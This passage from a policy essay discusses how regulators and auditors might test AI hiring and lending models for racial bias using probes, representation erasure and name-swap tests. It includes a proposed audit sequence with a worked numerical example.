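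Regulators could instead use internal evidence to decide what to test next. Probes are well suited to this because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. A regulator could encourage companies to probe their models by promising not to treat a positive result as a violation if the company follows it up properly. This is probably the best policy for most systems today.

Requiring intervention tests makes sense in a narrower set of cases, such as a widely used hiring model with a large, unexplained disparity. The regulator would need to specify the controls, above all that edits be of a size that occurs naturally in the model and be compared with edits in random directions. The rule should also cover vendors that rent a model and see only its text output. Otherwise, it would reward lenders for choosing systems that nobody can examine.

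Swisher proposes limiting how much a system's decisions reveal about race, and would also require "classification impact assessments", modelled partly on environmental ones. These would be a natural place to report internal tests. But Colorado has just abandoned impact assessments for AI, which suggests they are hard to sustain politically.

### What would happen if the law penalised the representation?

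Suppose a regulator fined every lender whose model had activations from which a probe could recover race with an AUC above 0.7. The lender using the 3q model would be fined even though the model ignores g, because a probe can recover g perfectly from its activations.

A developer could hide race from the regulator's probe, much as Liu and colleagues hid it at the last token to protect patients' privacy. If the regulator tested only the activations at that token, the model would pass, even though race could still be recovered from other activations.

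The lender could also erase g. This wouldn't change any decisions or the gap in approval rates, because the 3q model never used g. The lender would still fail the test, because q alone predicts race with an AUC of about 0.78 when qualifications differ between the groups as in the earlier example. To get the AUC below 0.7, the lender would have to discard information about people's qualifications.

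Erasure can make outcomes less equal. The formula 3q − 1.5g + 1.5, which corrected for biased ratings of Black applicants, passed two thirds of each group. If the employer sets g to zero to satisfy the regulator, the formula becomes 3q + 1.5. Two thirds of white applicants still pass, but only one third of Black applicants do.

The fine would also make bias harder to measure. A developer can remove the simple, linear traces of race but leave more complicated ones, as Kim and colleagues did with their X-ray models, and the model might still use those. An auditor who looked for a race direction in such a model wouldn't find one to erase, and might wrongly conclude that race had no effect. Companies would also have a reason to stop recording applicants' race, since the records would mainly help someone fine them, and without those records nobody could calculate an accurate impact ratio.

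A limit on recoverability is easier to defend as a privacy rule. If a hospital sends activations to another company, the harm is that the company might learn a patient's race, whether or not any model uses it. The hospital should then test the exact activations it sends. Passing that test wouldn't show that the hospital's own decisions were fair.

### An order for an audit

An auditor can keep costs down by running the cheapest tests first and looking inside the model only if those leave something unexplained. Before testing, she should record the model's version, prompt and settings, because her results apply only to that configuration.

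| Test | Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Compare pass rates on real decisions | Large gap | Asking whether the criteria are necessary and whether a fairer model exists |
| Swap names and other cues | More changes than when she reruns identical applications, mostly against one group | Finding that the model used the cue, and requiring a correction |
| Probe the activations | Race is recoverable beyond what qualifications predict | Running an intervention test, but no penalty |
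| Erase race at natural size | More changes than random edits cause, with qualifications intact | Finding that the model probably used race, and looking for the cue responsible |
| Vary that cue in realistic applications | The same group does worse | Requiring a correction, and reviewing past rejections |

Suppose a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.70 for Black applicants. An auditor takes 1,000 real applications and swaps the names, which changes 4 decisions, about as many as when she reruns the applications unchanged. A probe of the tool's activations predicts race much more accurately than the listed qualifications do. She then erases race from the activations, and 70 decisions change, compared with 12 when she erases random directions of the same size. Of those 70 changes, 60 give an interview to a Black applicant or take one away from a white applicant. These results would be good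 evidence that the tool uses race through some cue other than the name. She could then use gradients to look for the cue, and vary it in realistic applications to confirm the result.

If erasing the model's representation of race had changed only 13 decisions, she would have no evidence that the representation caused the gap. She should then examine the qualifications, which may be irrelevant to the job or may reflect biased ratings. A clean internal test shouldn't end the audit, because the employer could still be liable for disparate impact.

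Some audits can skip the internal test. If swapping names had changed 100 decisions, almost all against Black applicants, the auditor wouldn't need a probe to show that the tool treats names differently, though she might still use one to help the vendor repair it. If pass rates are similar and name tests find nothing, a regulator could reasonably require internal tests only for a random sample of such systems and for any that affect very large numbers of people. Without the random sample, vendors would know that a model that passes the standard name test will never be examined more closely.
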